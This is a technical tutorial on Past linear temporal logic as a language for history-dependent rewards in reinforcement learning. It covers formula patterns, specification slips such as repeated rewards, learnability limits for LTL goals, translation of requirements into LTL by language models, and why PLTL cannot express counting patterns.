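# Rewarding agents for patterns in their history: Past LTL reward formulas and whether neural networks learn to track them

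## Rewards that depend on history, and the notation for writing them

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns how to act from numerical rewards. Most of the theory assumes that each reward depends only on the current situation and the program's action. A history-dependent reward depends on the sequence of events so far. Past linear temporal logic (PLTL) is a formal language for stating exactly which sequences produce such a reward.

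In an automated system that releases software, three kinds of event can occur: a reviewer approves the code (a), a developer changes it (c), or the system deploys it to users (d). A deployment should earn one unit of reward if a reviewer has approved the code and nobody has changed it since. Suppose the events arrive in the order a, d, d, c, d, a, d, with the steps numbered from 0. The deployments at steps 1 and 2 each earn the reward, because nobody has changed the code since the approval at step 0. The deployment at step 4 earns nothing, because a developer changed the code at step 3. The deployment at step 6 earns the reward, because a reviewer approved the changed code at step 5.

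A rule that depends only on the current event cannot assign these rewards correctly. It would give every deployment the same reward, but the deployment at step 2 should get 1 and the one at step 4 should get 0. A rule that depends on the last k events also fails, for any fixed k. An approval followed by k deployments and a code change followed by k deployments end in the same k events, but the final deployment should be rewarded only in the first case.

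### Agents, rewards and decision processes

The agent is whatever chooses the actions, here the release system, and a policy is its rule for choosing them. A reward is a number the agent receives at a step. The discounted return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, with the reward at step i multiplied by βⁱ for some fixed β between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The rewards for the seven steps above are 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. With β = 0.9, their discounted return is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.53, or about 2.24.

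The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) defines it by five components: a finite set of states, an initial state, a finite set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function R that assigns a number to each state. Other versions let the reward depend on the action too. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next and to the agent's reward. Under that assumption, a policy needs only the current state as input, and efficient algorithms can find the policy with the highest expected return.

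A history-dependent reward alters one of the five components. The reward function now takes the whole sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sᵢ as its input, where before it took sᵢ alone. The quantity to maximise changes accordingly:

- ordinary MDP: the expected value of Σ βⁱ R(sᵢ)
- history-dependent reward: the expected value of Σ βⁱ R(s₀, …, sᵢ)

When rewards depend on history, the probabilities of moving between states don't change, but a policy may need to consider the history as well as the current state. Researchers call such rewards non-Markovian. Thiébaux and colleagues give an example with two states, s₀ and s₁. A proposition p is false in s₀ and true in s₁, and the agent earns a reward only the first time p is true. The agent is therefore rewarded at the last step of the sequence s₀, s₁ but not at the last step of s₀, s₁, s₁, although both sequences end in the same state.

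Whether a reward counts as history-dependent depends partly on what the designer includes in the state. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, give the example of a reward for bringing coffee only if someone requested it earlier and nobody has served it yet. This reward is non-Markovian if the state records only current requests and deliveries, but it becomes Markovian if the state also records open requests. The release system needs only one stored bit, which records whether the latest approval still covers the code.

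That repair is easy in this example but can be hard in others. Thiébaux and colleagues describe a care robot that earns a reward for making sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours, and another for visiting all the rooms of a ward repeatedly in a given order. They note that working out by hand what such a robot's state must record is very difficult in general. A designer is better off stating the reward condition in a precise language and letting an algorithm work out the extra state.

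### Propositions, traces and automata

A proposition is a yes-or-no fact about one time step, such as "a reviewer gave approval". Agents usually observe log entries, images or text, and a labelling function decides from these raw observations which propositions are true at each step. Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, call this component a symbol grounding function. They list the need for a ready-made one among the restrictive assumptions that approaches based on temporal logic or automata often make. Labelling errors can cause a formula to give the wrong reward. For example, if the labelling function misses the code change at step 3, the deployment at step 4 earns a reward that it should not.

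A trace is the finite sequence of events or states so far, with one entry per time step. Formally, each entry is the set of propositions true at that step, so it may be empty or contain several propositions. In the running example, exactly one event occurs per step, so a single letter can represent each entry.

The language of a formula is the set of all finite traces for which the formula is true at the last step. For the release condition, a trace is in the language if its last event is d, an a occurs somewhere before it, and no c comes between them. The traces (a, d) and (a, d, d) are therefore in the language, but (a, d, d, c, d) is not. At each step i, the agent receives the reward if the trace up to and including step i is in the language.

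A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) can carry out this test while reading the trace from left to right. It has a finite set of states, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that determines the next state from the current state and event. The DFA accepts a trace if the last event leaves it in an accepting state. Three states are enough for the release condition: "not approved", "approved" and "good deployment". The automaton starts in "not approved", and only "good deployment" is accepting. Event a always leads to "approved", and event c always leads to "not approved". Event d leads to "good deployment" from "approved" or "good deployment", and has no effect in "not approved". On the example trace, the automaton reaches "good deployment" at steps 1, 2 and 6.

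### The syntax and semantics of PLTL

PLTL extends ordinary propositional logic with operators that refer to earlier steps. De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues, in *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2020), build all formulas from propositions with four constructions. With letters in place of their symbols, the grammar is:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | Yφ | φ S φ

Here p is any proposition, ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Y means "at the previous step" (the letter comes from "yesterday"), and S means "since". A formula is true or false at a particular step i of a particular trace, according to these rules:

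- p is true at step i if the trace's entry for step i contains p.
- ¬φ is true at step i if φ is not true there.
- φ ∧ ψ is true at step i if φ and ψ are both true there.
- Yφ is true at step i if i ≥ 1 and φ is true at step i − 1.
- φ S ψ is true at step i if there is a step k ≤ i at which ψ is true, and φ is true at every step j with k < j ≤ i.

The formula is true of the trace as a whole if it is true at the last step.

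A designer could overlook two details of these rules. The first is that step 0 has no previous step, so Yφ is false there for every φ. Y¬c and ¬Yc therefore differ at step 0, where Y¬c is false and ¬Yc is true. The second detail is that the rule for S does not require φ to hold at step k itself. If an approval and a code change could fall in the same step, ¬c S a would be true at that step, and the approval would still count despite the change. To make the change void the approval, the designer would have to write ¬c S (a ∧ ¬c).

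Three further operators are abbreviations:

- Oφ, "now or at some earlier step", stands for true S φ.
- Hφ, "at every step so far", stands for ¬O¬φ.
- Pφ, "at some strictly earlier step", stands for YOφ.

In this notation the release condition is d ∧ (¬c S a), which means that a deployment is happening now and there has been no code change since an approval. Its truth values on the example trace are as follows.

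| Step | Event | ¬c S a | d ∧ (¬c S a) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | true | false | approval now, but no deployment |
| 1 | d | true | **true** | approval at step 0, no change since |
| 2 | d | true | **true** | approval at step 0, no change since |
| 3 | c | false | false | code change now |
| 4 | d | false | false | change at step 3, no approval after it |
| 5 | a | true | false | new approval, but no deployment |
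| 6 | d | true | **true** | approval at step 5, no change since |

The simpler operators O and H are not enough. The formula d ∧ Oa requires only that an approval occurred at some point, so it is wrongly true at step 4. Adding H¬c, which requires that no code change has ever occurred, corrects step 4 but makes the formula wrongly false at step 6, because the change at step 3 rules out every later deployment. With S, only code changes since the latest approval matter.

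Thiébaux and colleagues write a reward function as a set of pairs, each with a formula and a number. The reward at a step is the sum of the numbers whose formulas are true at that step. The running example has the single pair (d ∧ (¬c S a) : 1).

Sources define these operators differently. The letters P and H go back to the logician Arthur Prior, whose versions both exclude the present step, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999) explains. This matches the definition of P above but not that of H. The encyclopedia also distinguishes a "strict" S, common in philosophy, from the version computer scientists usually use, which includes the present step. On the example trace, the strict version would reverse the value of ¬c S a at steps 0, 3 and 5, but the full formula's values would not change because none of those steps is a deployment.

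Temporal logics of the future can express such conditions too, but less directly. De Giacomo and colleagues compare two ways of stating that a robot is now at location 23 and has passed through location 12. In past notation this is p₂₃ ∧ Op₁₂. A future formula starts from the beginning of the trace, so it has to state that the robot will at some point be at location 12, that it will then or later be at location 23, and that the trace ends at that moment. The past form is also convenient for rewards because its truth at each step is settled as soon as the step occurs. In one of their examples, which has the same form as the release condition, a task is done and the robot has stayed in clean areas since its decontamination.

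### Origins of the approach

Prior developed temporal logic in the 1950s to treat philosophical questions about time, and Hans Kamp added "since" and "until" in a 1968 dissertation. In 1977 the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL), which became a standard tool for specifying and verifying the behaviour of programs. LTL had no past operators, though De Giacomo and colleagues credit a 1985 paper by Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck with observing that some specifications are easier to write with them. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, were the first to attach rewards to past formulas. They assigned values to the formulas and gave an algorithm that converts the resulting decision process into an equivalent ordinary MDP, which standard methods can solve. In *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (1997), they used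 the same logic for actions whose effects depend on history. *Reward Machines for Deep RL* (2024) still follows this basic plan. It starts from a vocabulary of propositions, combines them with temporal operators, and translates the result into an automaton that a learning agent can use.

### Two questions

A PLTL formula can specify the release condition, as the table shows, but not some other patterns. PLTL defines exactly the star-free languages, which exclude, for instance, the set of traces that consist of an even number of deployments and nothing else.

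The second question is whether a learner comes to track the pattern. An agent that receives the automaton's current state as an input has no need to. An agent that sees only the events must work out whether the latest approval still stands, and a good reward record is weak evidence that it does so. For example, a release system that deploys only in the step directly after an approval earns the reward on every deployment, yet it tracks nothing beyond the last event and would miss the deployment at step 2. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) therefore measures reward and tracking separately, using automata whose state the agent never sees. The events the agent has observed fully determine that state, so the agent doesn't have to guess at hidden facts. The remaining question is whether training on reward leads a network to compute the state and remember it.

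## Writing the reward formula

The formula d ∧ (¬c S a) accurately translates the sentence "reward a deployment if a reviewer has approved the code and nobody has changed it since". The sentence itself has a gap, because it leaves open whether deploying the same code twice should earn two rewards. A designer can catch many such gaps before training with a short procedure:

1. List the events that matter, and note which of them can happen in the same step.
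2. State in words at which moments the agent should earn a reward.
3. Write the formula, starting from a standard pattern if one fits.
4. Evaluate the formula on short traces, including some on which the agent should earn nothing.

The list of events becomes the set of propositions. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) leaves the choice of propositions to the programmer, who must also build the labelling function if none exists. The paper's labelling function takes the previous state, the action and the new state as input, so a proposition can describe a change, such as entering a room.

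The second step specifies moments because the agent earns the reward at every time step where the formula is true. A description of a whole good run, such as "the code was approved and then deployed", does not specify when to give the reward, since it is true at deployment and at every later time step.

### Standard patterns

The 1996 paper by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove lists useful patterns, and Thiébaux and colleagues repeat most of them. In the table below, f is the condition to reward, q is a command or request, and g₁ and g₂ are other events. Yᵏ stands for k copies of Y, so Yᵏf means that f was true exactly k steps ago.

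| Moments that earn the reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| every occurrence of f | f |
| every step from the first occurrence of f onwards | Of |
| only the first occurrence of f | f ∧ ¬YOf |
| every step, as long as f has never failed | Hf |
| an occurrence of f with no other in the previous k steps | f ∧ ¬(Yf ∨ … ∨ Yᵏf) |
| f directly after a command | f ∧ Yq |
| f at most k steps after a command | f ∧ (Yq ∨ … ∨ Yᵏq) |
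| every f after the first command | f ∧ YOq |
| only the first f after each command | f ∧ Y(¬f S q) |
| g₁, g₂ and f in three consecutive steps | YYg₁ ∧ Yg₂ ∧ f |
| f after g₂, and g₂ after g₁, with gaps allowed | f ∧ P(g₂ ∧ Pg₁) |
| f after both g₁ and g₂, in either order | f ∧ Pg₁ ∧ Pg₂ |

The formula for the first f after each command is easiest to read from the inside out. ¬f S q is true if someone gave a command and f has not occurred since. Y applies this test to the previous step, and the outer f requires that f is happening now. On the trace q, f, f, q, q, f, numbered from 0, the formula is true at steps 1 and 5. The f at step 2 gets no reward because f already occurred at step 1, after the command. The commands at steps 3 and 4 lead to only one reward, at step 5.

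Leaving out the Y breaks this pattern. The formula f ∧ (¬f S q) requires f to be true now, but ¬f S q requires f to be false now unless a command arrives in this step. The formula can therefore be true only when the command and the response occur in the same step, and it is never true on the trace above.

Thiébaux and colleagues write the pattern with the k-step gap as f ∧ Y¬f ∧ … ∧ Yᵏ¬f. This is not equivalent to the version in the table, because Y is false at step 0, which makes their version false throughout the first k steps. With f = d and k = 2, the table's version is true at step 1 of the release trace a, d, d, c, d, a, d, while theirs is not true at any step. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017) avoid this problem in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces* by placing the negation outside Y, as in the table.

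The other trap is that every occurrence of f restarts the waiting period, even one that earns no reward. If f is true at every step, the agent earns a reward only at step 0. A designer may instead want the waiting period to run from the last reward, so that the same history earns rewards at steps 0, k + 1, 2k + 2 and so on. That rule requires counting in cycles, which PLTL cannot express.

### Repeated rewards and other slips

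On the release trace, d ∧ (¬c S a) is true at steps 1, 2 and 6, although at step 2 the system only deploys the same code again. Suppose a reviewer approves the code at step 0 and the system then deploys it at every later step. With β = 0.9, the discounted return is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + … = 9, compared with 0.9 for a single deployment at step 1. An agent that maximises this reward will therefore keep redeploying.

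If the designer wants each approval to earn at most one reward, the formula has to require that no earlier deployment has used the approval up:

d ∧ ¬c ∧ Y((¬c ∧ ¬d) S a)

This is the pattern for the first f after each command, with approval as the command, plus the condition that a code change cancels the approval. At step 1 the formula is true because the previous step was an approval. At step 2 it is false because the previous step was a deployment, which breaks the condition ¬d. At steps 4 and 6 it gives the same results as the original formula. The agent therefore earns two rewards instead of three, and the discounted return falls from 2.24 to 1.43.

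The separate ¬c matters only if a code change and a deployment can happen in the same step. The Y requires the approval to come in an earlier step than the deployment, whereas the original formula also accepts an approval in the same step.

Short test traces make these differences visible. The numbers in the table are the steps at which each formula is true.

| Trace | d ∧ (¬c S a) | d ∧ ¬c ∧ Y((¬c ∧ ¬d) S a) |
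|---|---|---|
| d | none | none |
| a, d | 1 | 1 |
| a, c, d | none | none |
| a, d, d | 1, 2 | 1 |
| a, c, a, d | 3 | 3 |
| a, d, a, d | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| a, d, d, c, d, a, d | 1, 2, 6 | 1, 6 |

On the trace a, d, a, d, the reviewer approves the same code twice, and the repaired formula rewards the system for deploying it each time. If each version of the code should earn only one reward, this formula still rewards deployments too often. Let g stand for d ∧ (¬c S a), a deployment of approved code. Then g ∧ ¬Y(¬c S g) is true only at the first such deployment since the last code change. On a, d, a, d it is true only at step 1. On the seven-step trace it is true at steps 1 and 6, the same steps as the repaired formula, so a designer who tested only that trace would miss the difference.

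Rewarding an agent twice for the same task is a common problem, and Camacho and colleagues guard against it in their example. A robot must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. They write the task once in PLTL and once in a future-time logic, and both versions include a clause that stops the robot from earning the reward again on a later visit to the office. In the PLTL version, the clause requires that the robot had not yet collected coffee at any earlier office visit.

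A misplaced O causes a more severe version of the same error. O(d ∧ (¬c S a)) means that a good deployment has happened at some point, so after its first success the agent gets the reward at every step, whatever it does. On the release trace, the formula is true at all six steps from step 1 onwards, including the code change at step 3 and the unapproved deployment at step 4.

### Future formulas, "$" formulas and reward machines

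A designer can write the same reward rules in other notations. The table below gives the rule of one reward per approval in four of them, assuming exactly one event per step.

| Notation | Rule |
|---|---|
| PLTL | d ∧ Y((¬c ∧ ¬d) S a) |
| LTLf | F(a ∧ X((¬c ∧ ¬d) U (d ∧ last))) |
| LDLf | ⟨true*; a; (¬c ∧ ¬d)*; d⟩ end |
| "$" logic | G(a → X((¬c ∧ ¬d) U (c ∨ (d ∧ $)))) |

LTLf, linear temporal logic on finite traces, describes a trace from its first step forward, using the operators X ("at the next step"), F ("now or at some later step"), G ("now and at every later step") and U ("until"). The proposition "last" marks the end of the trace. The LTLf formula in the table requires an approval at some step, followed by a deployment at the final step, with no change or other deployment in between. A program evaluates the formula on the trace so far to decide the reward at each step.

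LTLf and PLTL can define exactly the same sets of traces, so the choice between them is a matter of convenience. Brafman and colleagues prefer future logics because these are more widely used and, they believe, more natural to designers. But a past logic better suits one of their own examples, in which a robot may enter a restricted area only if it has received permission since its last entry. With p for permission and r for entry, the PLTL formula is H(r → Y(¬r S p)), where r → x means that x is true whenever r is. An LTLf formula for this rule must also exist, since the two logics are equally expressive. Brafman and colleagues considered that "very unlikely" because LTLf cannot in general tell different occurrences of the same proposition apart.

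Brafman and colleagues recommend LDLf, linear dynamic logic on finite traces, which combines temporal logic with regular expressions. The LDLf rule in the table lists the stages of a good trace in order: any events, an approval, any number of steps with neither a change nor a deployment, and a final deployment. LDLf can also define sets of traces that PLTL cannot, such as the set of all traces of even length.

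The "$" logic of Thiébaux and colleagues is a future logic with an extra symbol, $, which means "the agent receives the reward now". Its "until" is weak, so the awaited event may never happen. A formula in this logic is a constraint that links events to rewards, and the agent receives only the rewards it requires. A program determines these rewards step by step, granting one only if giving no reward at the current step would contradict the formula. Under the rule in the table, a deployment after an approval requires a reward, whereas a code change satisfies the constraint without one.

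Thiébaux and colleagues designed this logic for planning algorithms that construct only the part of the decision process they need. However, some of its formulas make no sense as reward rules. For example, Xp → $ requires a reward now if p will be true at the next step, which nobody can know yet. G(p → $) ∨ G(¬p → $) requires a reward either whenever p is true or whenever p is false, without specifying which. A program can test for such defects, but the test is at least as hard as deciding whether a formula of the logic is valid. Brafman and colleagues also find the notation harder to read than LTLf. The "$" formula for rewarding p holding until q occurs is ¬q U ((¬p ∧ ¬q) ∨ (q ∧ $)), while the LTLf formula is p U (q ∧ last).

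A designer can also write a reward machine instead of a formula. A reward machine is a finite automaton that outputs a reward on each transition. The rule of one reward per approval needs two states, "approval available" and "no approval available". Event a leads to "approval available", and event c leads to "no approval available". A deployment earns 1 and uses up the approval if one is available; otherwise it earns 0 and leaves the state unchanged. To allow repeated rewards, as d ∧ (¬c S a) does, the designer changes one arrow so that a rewarded deployment leaves the approval available. Drawing the machine makes the decision about repeated deployments hard to overlook.

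Reward machines become tedious to write by hand when the rule involves several conditions or a time limit. For "f at most k steps after a command", the designer must draw a separate state for each possible number of steps since the command, whereas the formula only gets longer. Camacho and colleagues argue that no single notation suits every task, and propose that designers write in whichever language fits and let software translate the result into a reward machine, so that one learning algorithm works for all of them. PLTL is the most direct choice for rewards like the release rule, which concern a present event and what led up to it. LDLf suits tasks described as a procedure from start to finish.

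### Goals that finite data cannot settle

We can tell at every step whether a past formula is true, but standard LTL describes infinite sequences, and its formulas can remain undecided however many steps we have seen. F h ("eventually h") is known to be true as soon as h occurs, but no finite run can show that it is false. A single q shows that G ¬q ("never q") is false, but no finite run can show that it is true. No finite run can show whether GF d ("there will always be another deployment") is true or false.

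In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved that an algorithm can learn to satisfy an LTL formula with a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of initial steps always decides whether it is true. The agent has to maximise the probability that the formula is true of the whole infinite run, in an environment whose transition probabilities it does not know. Under the PAC guarantee, for any error ε and failure probability δ, the algorithm must find a policy within ε of the best possible one with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples it needs may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

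The core of the proof is an example with two possible environments. The agent starts in state g and has two actions. One action leads to the goal state h with probability p, and the other leads to a dead end q with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays in g. The two environments differ only in which action can lead to h. An agent that always chooses that action reaches h with probability 1, and an agent that always chooses the other never reaches it.

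The agent can tell the environments apart only by leaving g at least once. The probability that N samples include no such exit is at least (1 − p)ᴺ, and in that case the agent can only guess, with at least a one-half chance of error in one of the two environments. To keep the failure probability below δ, it needs ½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, which gives

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, this comes to 161 samples if p = 0.01 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the agent does not know p, no fixed number of samples is enough. Yang and colleagues also ran existing LTL learning algorithms on this example with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

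Discounted rewards avoid this problem because they give little weight to distant successes. If the agent earns 1 on reaching h, the value of always taking the good action is βp / (1 − β(1 − p)), which is about 0.009 for β = 0.9 and p = 0.001. Choosing the wrong action therefore lowers the value by less than 0.01, so an agent with an allowed error of 0.1 doesn't need to find out which action is better.

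*Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) explains that PAC algorithms for discounted rewards have existed for decades. These algorithms also apply to PLTL rewards once the state includes the relevant history. The guarantee depends on discounting or a fixed time limit, and writing the formula in the past tense is not enough to provide it. A designer who asked an agent to maximise the probability that d ∧ (¬c S a) is ever true would still be setting an "eventually" goal, with all of its difficulties. With a limit of H steps, the designer can give a reward of 1 at the end if the condition was met, so that maximising the reward also maximises the probability of success.

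Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that for some LTL goals, no conversion into discounted rewards preserves the best policies, even if the rewards come from a reward machine. Jothimurugan and colleagues illustrate the conflict between discounting and "eventually" goals with a choice between two actions. One reaches the goal in the next step with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails forever. The other leads to a waiting state, from which the agent moves to the goal with a small probability ε at each step. The second action is better for "eventually reach the goal" because it eventually succeeds with probability 1.

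If the agent earns 1 for every step at the goal and the discount factor is 0.9, then for ε = 0.01 the first action is worth 4.5 and the second about 0.74, so the agent prefers the first. A discount factor close enough to 1 would reverse this preference, but for any fixed factor, a small enough ε restores it. Alur and colleagues also proved, independently of Yang and colleagues, that no PAC algorithm exists for goals of the form "eventually reach" or "always avoid".

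Researchers have found ways to work with weaker guarantees. Yang and colleagues mention algorithms that assume a known lower bound on the transition probabilities, and others that output whatever error bound they reach in the time available, even if that bound is useless. Other methods replace the LTL goal with adjustable rewards that match it only as their parameters approach a limit. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) calls these rewards proxies for the true goal, because no actual parameter setting reaches the limit.

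The limitation on general LTL goals still stood in October 2026. That month, *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) presented the first algorithm that converges to the best policy for "eventually" goals without estimating the transition probabilities or converting the goal into rewards. The algorithm requires an MDP in which the agent cannot postpone the end of a run forever, but a standard transformation brings any MDP into this form. Convergence is guaranteed only in the limit, so a user cannot tell from the guarantee when the policy is good enough.

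### How reliably people and language models write formulas

Most of the evidence on errors concerns future-time logics, so it applies to PLTL only indirectly. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) was the first study of how people misunderstand LTL. It used three written surveys and a round of think-aloud interviews over two years. Participants translated between English and formulas and judged whether formulas were true of particular traces. Researchers who work in formal methods and robotics made errors similar to those of learners.

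Language models can now write many formulas correctly, but their reliability varies greatly with the requirement. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested six models on 15 requirements in ordinary English, giving each model five attempts per requirement. Overall, about 75% of first attempts were correct. Every attempt succeeded on two requirements, but only 17% succeeded on the hardest, which four of the six models failed in all five attempts. Asking a model again therefore helps with only some requirements, and a designer cannot easily tell in advance which ones.

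The errors resemble the slips described above. *RESTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from a small fine-tuned model that wrote formulas about sensor signals. The model translated "remains less than 0.3" with the operator for "eventually" instead of "always". In another case it dropped one of two conditions, so a car's rear brake would respond to an obstacle even when the car was not in reverse.

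Matching words to propositions is another source of error. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) compared three translation systems in three simulated settings and found that 26% to 60% of the final formulas were correct. The systems handled the logical structure well but lost most of their accuracy when matching phrases in the text to objects and events in the setting.

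Constraints on a model's output can rule out malformed formulas. In *LTLGuard* (2026), small models improved substantially when software enforced LTL syntax and supplied relevant examples. But *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) points out that a syntactically correct formula can still have the wrong meaning. For example, a syntax checker accepts both d ∧ (¬c S a) and its repaired version.

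Comparing the formulas' meanings is more useful. Two PLTL formulas are equivalent if they are true of the same traces, and a program can check this by translating both into automata. If they differ, the program can return a shortest trace on which one is true and the other is false. For the original and the repaired release formula, that trace is a, d, d. A designer who has two people or models write the formula independently can run this check and then decide a concrete question, such as whether the second deployment should earn a reward.

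## Which reward patterns Past LTL can define, and which it cannot

A reward machine with two states can reward every second deployment, but no PLTL formula can express this rule. PLTL defines exactly the star-free languages, and the histories that the rule rewards do not form a star-free language.

### Star-free languages

A language is star-free if we can build it from single events in finitely many steps, using only union, concatenation and complement. The concatenation of two languages contains every trace made of a trace from the first followed by a trace from the second. The complement of a language contains every trace that is not in it. Ordinary regular expressions also have the star, which allows any number of repetitions and lets us build every regular language, meaning every language that some DFA recognises.

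The release condition is star-free. Let ALL be the set of all traces, which is the complement of the empty language. Let N be the complement of ALL · c · ALL, so N contains the traces without a code change. The traces that satisfy d ∧ (¬c S a) are then ALL · a · N · d.

A language can be star-free even if people usually write it with a star. The expression (ad)* stands for traces that alternate between approvals and deployments, starting with an approval and ending with a deployment. We can describe the same traces without a star, as those that do not start with d, end with a, contain a c, or contain the same event twice in a row.

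The theorem about PLTL builds on older results. Wilke (1999), in *Classifying Discrete Temporal Properties*, traces the subject to Marcel-Paul Schützenberger, who characterised the star-free languages by their automata in 1965. Kamp showed in 1968 that temporal logic with past and future operators is as expressive as first-order logic, and in 1971 Robert McNaughton and Seymour Papert linked first-order logic to Schützenberger's automata. A first-order formula here is a statement about individual steps and their order. The release condition, for example, states that the last step is a deployment and some step x has an approval with no code change after it.

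Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck stated the result for past formulas in 1985. Gretton writes in *A More Expressive Behavioral Logic for Decision-Theoretic Planning* that they did not prove that such formulas cannot count in cycles, and gives a direct proof. Pnueli and Zuck's *In and out of temporal logic* (1993) gives translations in both directions between temporal logic on finite sequences and star-free expressions.

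### A test on the automaton

We can decide whether a PLTL formula exists for a pattern by examining the pattern's automaton. Wilke explains that temporal logic can define a regular language if and only if its minimal DFA, the one with the fewest states, has no counter. An automaton has a counter if repeating the same non-empty sequence of events can take it through a cycle of at least two different states.

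The DFA has to be minimal because a larger one may contain a counter that doesn't affect which traces it accepts. For example, an automaton that switches between two accepting states at every event has a counter, but it accepts every trace, and the formula "true" defines that language.

The minimal DFA for the release condition has the three states "not approved", "approved" and "good deployment". There are infinitely many words to check, but they have only four different effects:

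| Word | from "not approved" | from "approved" | from "good deployment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| only d's | not approved | good deployment | good deployment |
| ends in a | approved | approved | approved |
| ends in an a followed by one or more d's | good deployment | good deployment | good deployment |
| ends in a c, or in a c followed by d's | not approved | not approved | not approved |

In each of the last three rows, every state leads to the same state, so no two states can form a cycle. In the first row, "approved" leads to "good deployment", but further deployments never lead back to "approved". The automaton therefore has no counter, as we would expect for a pattern that has a Past LTL formula.

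The part of the condition that needs memory, ¬c S a, is simpler still. Its automaton has two states, on and off. It turns on at a, turns off at c, and stays as it is at d.

The pattern "the last event was d", whose formula is d, also passes. Its automaton has two states, and each event sends both to the same state, so every word does too.

"An even number of deployments so far" fails the test because the word d leads from its "even" state to its "odd" state and back. "The number of deployments is divisible by three" also fails, because d leads from remainder 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and from 2 back to 0. On the release trace a, d, d, c, d, a, d, the first pattern is true at steps 0, 2, 3 and 6, and the second at steps 0, 4 and 5. An automaton can track either pattern. The obstacle is not the amount of memory, since tracking parity takes one bit, the same as the approval switch.

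### Why PLTL cannot count in cycles

Gretton uses an equivalent definition without automata. A regular language is noncounting if there is a number n such that, for all traces x, y and z, the trace x yⁿ z is in the language exactly when x yⁿ⁺¹ z is. In other words, after n repetitions of y, one more doesn't change whether the trace is in the language. No such n exists for the even-number pattern, because one more deployment always changes whether the number of deployments is even.

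We can see why PLTL formulas are noncounting by evaluating one along a trace that ends in a long run of deployments. We call a formula settled once its value stays the same for the rest of the run.

- A proposition is settled from the first step of the run.
- ¬φ and φ ∧ ψ are settled as soon as their parts are.
- Yφ is settled one step after φ.
- φ S ψ is settled as soon as φ and ψ are. If ψ has settled on true, φ S ψ is true from then on. If both have settled on false, it is false from then on. If φ is true and ψ is false, φ S ψ keeps the value it had at the previous step.

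Every formula's truth value therefore stops changing within a number of deployments that depends only on how deeply its Y operators are nested. The correct answer to "is the number of deployments even?" changes with every deployment, so no formula can define this pattern. Gretton's proof also works through the formula part by part, but it covers repetitions of any word, so it also rules out a formula for an even number of approve-and-deploy cycles.

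The converse, that every automaton without a counter has a formula, is harder to prove. *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* uses one approach, which is to break the automaton down into a chain of on/off switches. Whether a switch turns on or off can depend on the current event and on the switches before it in the chain. If α turns a switch on, β turns it off, and the two are never true together, then ¬β S α is true exactly when the switch is on.

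The release condition needs one such switch. A parity bit does not fit this scheme because each deployment must flip it, so α and β would depend on the switch's own position. The formulas can be long, though De Giacomo and colleagues cite a result by Maler and Pnueli that a PLTL formula never needs to be more than exponentially larger than the automaton.

Past LTL can count up to a fixed number. For example, "at least three deployments so far" is O(d ∧ P(d ∧ Pd)). Its automaton moves forward one state at each of the first three deployments and then stays there.

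Whether a repeating pattern requires counting can depend on which propositions the trace records. Gretton gives the timing of traffic lights as an everyday example of a counting language. Suppose a light is red for three steps, green for two and orange for one, over and over. PLTL can express that the light has followed this cycle if the trace records the colours, because the latest few colours show how far through the cycle the light is. If the trace records only that time has passed, a formula would have to count steps modulo six, which no PLTL formula can do.

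### Permutation automata

In the automata for "even" and "divisible by three", no event leads from two different states to the same state. Allchin calls such a machine a permutation automaton, because each event only rearranges the states. The languages these automata recognise are called group languages. The release automaton is not a permutation automaton, since an approval leads from all three states to "approved", so what happened before it no longer matters. In a permutation automaton, two histories that lead to different states still lead to different states if the same events follow both.

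PLTL cannot define the pattern that a permutation automaton recognizes, unless the automaton accepts every trace or none. In every other case, the minimal version is also a permutation automaton and has at least two states. Some event must lead out of its start state, since the other states would otherwise be unreachable. Repeating that event eventually leads back to the start state, because the event only rearranges finitely many states, and the states visited along the way form a counter.

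A pattern without a permutation automaton can also be undefinable in PLTL. One example is the previous section's rule in which a waiting period runs from the last reward. With a waiting period of one step, a deployment earns a reward unless the step before it earned one. The automaton has two states, "ready" and "just rewarded". A deployment leads from each state to the other, which is a counter, so no PLTL formula defines the rule. But an approval or a code change leads from both states to "ready", so the automaton is not a permutation automaton.

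Another example is the set of traces that consist of an even number of deployments and nothing else. Its automaton has a third state for traces that contain any other event, and both a and c lead to it from every state.

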